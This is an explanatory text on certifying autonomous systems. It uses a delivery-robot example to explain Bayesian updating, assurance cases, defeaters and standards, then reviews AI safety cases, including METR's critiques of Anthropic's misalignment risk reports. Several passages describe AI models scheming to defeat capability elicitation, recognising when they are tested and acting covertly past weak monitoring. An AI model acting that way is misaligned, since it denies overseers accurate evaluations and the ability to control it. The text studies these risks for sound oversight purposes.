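Evidence from use should change what the makers believe about their robot. Suppose that before release they were 90% confident that it fails on 0.5% of crossings, and thought the only alternative was 1%. Each failure in use is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the odds of that rate. Each success lowers those odds by about 0.5%. After 1,000 crossings with k failures, the odds of the higher rate have changed by a factor of

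(0.01/0.005)ᵏ × (0.99/0.995)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

With ten failures the factor is about 7, and the makers' confidence in the 0.5% rate falls from 90% to about 56%. With five failures the factor is about 0.2, and their confidence rises to about 98%. The makers can repeat this calculation every week instead of waiting for a serious accident.

A single failure can refute an assumption even when the overall failure rate is low, and the makers then have to find every proof and trial that relied on that assumption. The failure rate also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so a fall in reported failures may only mean that a monitor has stopped working.

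An update to the robot raises the opposite question, which is how much of the old evidence still applies. The answer depends on what has changed:

| Existing evidence | After a new vehicle detector | After new wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the seven-second rule | Valid if the new detector still reports every vehicle within 100 metres | Valid if crossings still take five seconds |
| Detector trials with cars at known distances | Repeat | Keep, if the camera's position is unchanged |
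| Timed crossings | Keep | Repeat |
| Conformal threshold | Recalculate | Keep, if the camera's position is unchanged |
| 585 crossings without a failure | Depends on how many decisions change | Repeat |

For the last row, the makers can replay recorded traffic to the old and new software and compare their decisions. If the robot moves in the same way as before, the update can cause new failures only where it changes a decision, so

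new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions that change

Suppose the two versions make the same decision in all 10,000 randomly chosen recordings. By the 3/n rule, they differ in at most 0.03% of cases. Adding this to the old bound of 0.51% gives a new bound of 0.54%. The confidence in this bound is at least 90%, because each bound in the sum has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the versions instead differ in 200 recordings, the new bound is about 2.7%, and the old trials alone no longer support the makers' promise about deliveries. The makers would have to review those 200 decisions or run new trials.

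The replay has to include the whole system. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a change to the software's predictions of other road users. Engineers who tested only the new predictions could have found them more accurate and missed the fault. Replays also can't show how other drivers would react if the robot behaved differently than it did in the recording.

The makers could therefore release the update to ten of their 100 robots first. Suppose it has a fault that appears once in 10,000 crossings. Ten robots make 300 crossings a day, so the first failure would occur after about 33 days on average, compared with about three days if the whole fleet had the update. The slower release gives the makers time to withdraw the update after one failure, but a trial of a week or two would probably end before the fault appeared.

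## Arguing for and reviewing certification

The robot's makers now have a proof, trial results, a list of assumptions and several monitors. Before the town lets the robot onto its roads, the makers must show how these support their claim that it is safe enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

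Suppose the makers claim that the robot can deliver groceries on ten approved roads, by day and at night, without endangering anyone, but its 585 failure-free crossings all took place in daylight. The makers divide their claim into five sub-claims, all of which must be true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is off the road before a vehicle arrives | Proof of the seven-second rule, speed survey | The road is dry and the sensor works | The sensor may report vehicles too late |
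| The sensor works by day | Trials with cars at known distances, 585 clean crossings | Reviewers notice every failure | Low sun may dazzle the camera |
| The sensor works at night | None | Darkness makes no difference | Nobody has tested it |
| The robot keeps out of standing water | A water probe found 98 of 100 floods | Floods in use resemble those in the tests | The probe missed two |
| Drivers do not brake hard or swerve | Film of 300 crossings with no such case | Drivers will keep reacting this way | They may grow careless once robots are common |

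Safety engineers call such objections defeaters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types. A film of a driver swerving would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that a sub-claim is false. Finding that reviewers had missed half of the close approaches would be an undermining defeater, because it casts doubt on the evidence. The objection that daytime trials don't show that the sensor works at night would be an undercutting defeater, because the trial evidence may be accurate but doesn't support the claim.

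The makers can answer an objection by changing the robot or by collecting more evidence. An unanswered objection becomes a residual doubt, a known weakness in the case that nobody has removed or refuted. The probe's missed floods are a residual doubt that is fairly easy to accept. If 1% of crossings are flooded, the probe misses 2% of those, and the robot fails on half of the flooded roads it enters, missed floods cause a failure on about one crossing in 10,000.

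### One unsupported assumption

The night-time sub-claim is a much bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in each of the other four but only 60% confident that the sensor works in the dark. Since all five have to be true, the reviewer can't be more than 60% confident in the whole claim, and more daytime trials would not raise that limit.

The trials are no better as evidence about the overall failure rate. If 30% of crossings take place after dark, and nobody knows how the robot performs then, the limit rises from 0.51% to

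0.7 × 0.51% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.4%

The makers could run night trials, or they could narrow the claim to daylight operation. The narrower claim depends on the robot being home before dark instead of on the sensor working in the dark. A robot that sets off at half past three on a December afternoon and waits a long time at a busy kerb might still be out after dark, so the makers would need a latest departure time and a plan for a robot that gets stuck. If the reviewer is also 99% confident that the robot will be home before dark, the five doubts add up to at most 5%, so confidence in the narrower claim is at least 95%, even if the doubts are related.

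The claim "without endangering anyone" is still too strong. A fleet of 100 robots would make about 2,100 daytime crossings a day, so at a failure rate of 0.51%, a vehicle would come too close about 11 times a day. The defensible claim is that on the approved roads, in daylight and with no standing water, a vehicle comes too close on no more than 0.51% of crossings. The town still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. It might allow ten robots, which at the same rate would mean about one such event a day, and demand better evidence before allowing a hundred.

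### What standards require

ISO published ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, in 2022. It deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor misreads a scene or a designer overlooked a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the robot, before anyone had thought about brass bands or new car parks, the division might be:

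| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry road with a clear view | A flooded road |
| Unknown | A brass band | A new car-park exit behind the parked van |

ISO 21448 requires developers to make known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk from both is acceptable. The standard doesn't set one failure rate for all vehicles, so developers have to choose and justify their own criteria and testing targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of incident. Deciding when to stop searching is the hardest part, because nobody can count undiscovered hazards, and the missing mass (the probability that the next scenario is of a kind not yet seen) doesn't measure how dangerous those scenarios are.

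Aviation starts from much stricter numbers. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure has to be extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added guidance for machine learning in a concept paper (second issue, March 2024). It covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not the most autonomous systems. In a process EASA calls learning assurance, developers have to define the operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions, and give limits on how much worse the trained model might do on new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards making such guidance part of its rules.

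EASA's approach combines a target failure rate, a process and a regulator's judgement. Neither the process nor testing alone can show that a neural network fails only once in a billion hours, so in practice the rest of the aircraft has to prevent the network's mistakes from becoming catastrophic.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 is part of a series on testing AI and covers the analysis side of verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. It offers guidance on choosing and using methods but does not set a pass mark. "TS" means technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects too unsettled for a full standard. The document was still a draft in mid-2025, so anyone citing it should check its current status.

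None of these documents would support the makers' night-time claim. Under ISO 21448, darkness is a known scenario that they haven't evaluated, and under EASA's guidance, their data don't cover the operating conditions. A standard can help a reviewer find this gap, but the makers would still need to run night trials or narrow their claim.

### Measuring confidence in an argument

The reviewer's figure of 99% in the robot example is invented. Barrett and colleagues investigated whether anyone could justify such figures for advanced AI models. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Developers using it first build a positive argument, in which evidence supports the main claim through logically valid steps. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and try to resolve them. Finally, they decide whether they can accept the residual doubts.

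Barrett and colleagues applied this to an existing template for arguing that an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Its two main sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new types of attack.

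To illustrate the second, the researchers invented a more detailed argument. In this argument, monitoring would detect any new type of attack within a day, and the developer would take the AI system offline within seven days of the attack. No new type of attack had caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one would not either. The argument has obvious weaknesses, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers try to avoid detection, and a company under commercial pressure might hesitate to shut down its product. The argument also assumes that AI-enabled attacks would do damage no faster than past ones.

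To put probabilities on doubts like these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close together. The panel estimated a 67% probability that developers would be reluctant to shut a system down and a 69% probability that serious attacks might stay undisclosed. Seven of the eight doubts got at least 62%. The exception, at 19%, was that a model might scheme and so defeat attempts to bring out its abilities through fine-tuning.

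The estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but this doesn't show that it is right. Fifty copies of one model share nearly all of its errors, which makes them a weaker panel than the nine different judges that were worth about two independent votes. The researchers tested the method on 100 forecasting questions and found it better calibrated than the human forecasters they compared it with. But those questions had known outcomes, unlike the question of whether a company would really shut down a profitable product.

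Even good estimates for each part may not give much confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true. If each has probability p and they are independent, the probability that all are true is p⁷. The more cautious method of adding up the doubts gives at least

1 − 7(1 − p)

Both methods require the confidence in each component, p, to be about 99.3% for 95% confidence in the fragment. If p were only 95%, the first method would give 70% confidence in the fragment and the second 65%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, so p would need to be even higher.

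This applies to arguments in which every component is essential. Several different pieces of evidence for the same claim can make it stronger, provided they would not all be misleading for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

Here C is the claim, and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence. The left side is how much E₂ raises confidence in C. It is large when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if C is true.

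Suppose the robot's makers are 80% confident in the daytime sensor after one trial, and a good sensor would pass another trial 90% of the time. If they repeat the trial on the same street, a faulty sensor might pass 80% of the time, so a pass would raise their confidence only to 82%. If they compare the camera with radar instead, and a faulty sensor would pass only 20% of the time, a pass would raise their confidence to 95%.

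Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments. Used that way, the calculation shows the robot's makers that a week of night trials would strengthen their case more than another thousand daytime crossings.

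### Unforeseen hazards and resilience

The makers could estimate how often the robot would miss a flood because they knew how often floods occurred and how often the robot failed in them. They have neither figure for a hazard that nobody has thought of. They also can't look for evidence against an objection nobody has raised, and experts can't assign a probability to a hazard nobody has described. A short list of residual doubts may therefore mean either that the makers were thorough or that they lacked imagination.

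One response is to rely more on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever the cause. The delivery robot could be light and slow, and the operator could be able to recall the whole fleet within a minute. The invented cyber argument also relies on resilience. It is meant to show that even if a new type of attack happened, people would notice it and shut the system down before the damage became too great.

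Resilience needs its own evidence, which can be hard to get, as the doubts about detection and shutdown show. The robot's makers can test a recall by ordering one on an ordinary day and timing it. A single shutdown drill by an AI developer is weaker evidence, because a real shutdown would cost far more and the people deciding might disagree about whether it was necessary. Resilience also does nothing for immediate or irreversible harm, such as an injury the robot causes before the fleet is recalled.

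Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, would start the safety case much earlier. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI take their name from established industries but leave out much of the practice. In those industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, reduce the risks through design, and record why they made each decision. AI safety cases tend to concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and often rest on the fact that the developer found no problem in it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aeroplane is safe because engineers made many earlier decisions that reduced the chance of a crash, not because it didn't crash in tests.

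They also criticise the cyber template for offering too little argument to connect its evidence to the claim of "no risk" from new types of attack. The version by Barrett and colleagues partly fixes this by adding intermediate claims that a reviewer can challenge one by one, but it was still written for a finished system. A fuller case would also cover what the developer did in training to limit the model's ability to attack computers, and who has the authority to shut the model down.

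Engineers understand how a wing's shape affects lift better than they understand how training affects a language model, so AI developers may be unable to make the kind of design argument that aerospace engineers can. This justifies adding resilience, but not leaving development out of the safety case. Records of training decisions would at least show which hazards the developer had considered before it had a product to defend. Without them, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

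### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The section is organised much like an assurance case, with eight main claims. Three of them are that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.

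Four sub-claims support the conclusion that such misalignment is "very unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models. Each sub-claim is worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify the stronger conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason is that models recognise when they are being tested, which would weaken both the tests of the new models and any experience that relied on tests of the old ones. Anthropic lists this residual doubt among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

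Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

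METR's evidence was incomplete because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would have seen the same rating of "low" but had reason to trust the monitoring more.

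This matters because an argument from limited capabilities no longer holds once a successor model is able to do harm, whereas alarms and safeguards might still work on a more capable model. A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The October review therefore supports a claim about the models that existed in July, but not the broader claim that Anthropic's methods would keep later models safe.

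For its November assessment, METR had much more access, but readers could see less of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers can't check whether it interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. Even with more access, METR was left with some uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

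METR has several times agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions but found the argument for it weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several sub-claims weak. METR relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. In its May review of the February risk report, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

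If a reviewer accepts the argument and not only its conclusion, the developer can reuse that argument for a similar model instead of making a new one each time. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would not show whether the reviewer had accepted the argument.

### Certify with stated doubts, or refuse

One argument for certifying a system with stated doubts is that every safety case has some. A regulator who refused every system with a residual doubt would have to ground all aircraft. Refusing a system also deprives people of whatever good it would have done, and nobody gains any evidence from its use. When granting a certificate, the regulator can limit the operating conditions and the number of machines, name the person responsible for each doubt, and set a fixed expiry date. The town could certify ten robots for six months of daylight deliveries, on condition that the makers withdraw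 them if failures exceed the agreed rate. It would then learn more about drivers' reactions than it could from another film of trial crossings.

Whether this is sensible depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a reviewer has doubt d that the case is sound, certifying is better on average than refusing when

harm if the case is wrong ÷ benefit if it is right < (1 − d)/d

With a doubt of 5%, the right side is 19. Ten slow robots that their makers can withdraw within a minute will probably meet this condition. If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as the system does good, the doubt has to be below about one in a million. The seven-component cyber argument could not reduce doubt to that level even if each component had a probability of 99.3%. So the 95% confidence that justifies a small trial of delivery robots is far too low for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe.

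The case for refusing is that a developer can state only the doubts it has noticed, and may choose not to state all of those. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A certificate issued before Anthropic noticed the gap would have omitted it, even with a careful list of doubts. Stating a doubt may also do little if nobody has to act on it. After a few renewals, people may treat the list as a formality, as Feakins and colleagues fear for safety cases in general.

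Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early even to verify most of AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems, because the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that scientists can judge it for themselves and the industry can develop shared standards. Publication would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. One objection is that some evidence would help competitors or attackers, and Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible.

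The two positions conflict less for the robot than for advanced AI. A town can certify daylight deliveries and refuse night ones, because it can keep the two apart and a mistake in daylight would be visible and limited. A developer can't separate a general-purpose model's safe uses from its dangerous ones so cleanly, and the harms might be irreversible. The arguments for refusing certification are therefore stronger for advanced AI, at least until the developer can support its case with more than the fact that its current models are too weak to do much damage.

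Refusing to certify a system works only if someone can enforce the refusal. METR can publish a critical review, but it can't stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the latest version of its safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under such a policy, when a reviewer finds the evidence in a developer's argument inadequate, that developer still decides whether to proceed.
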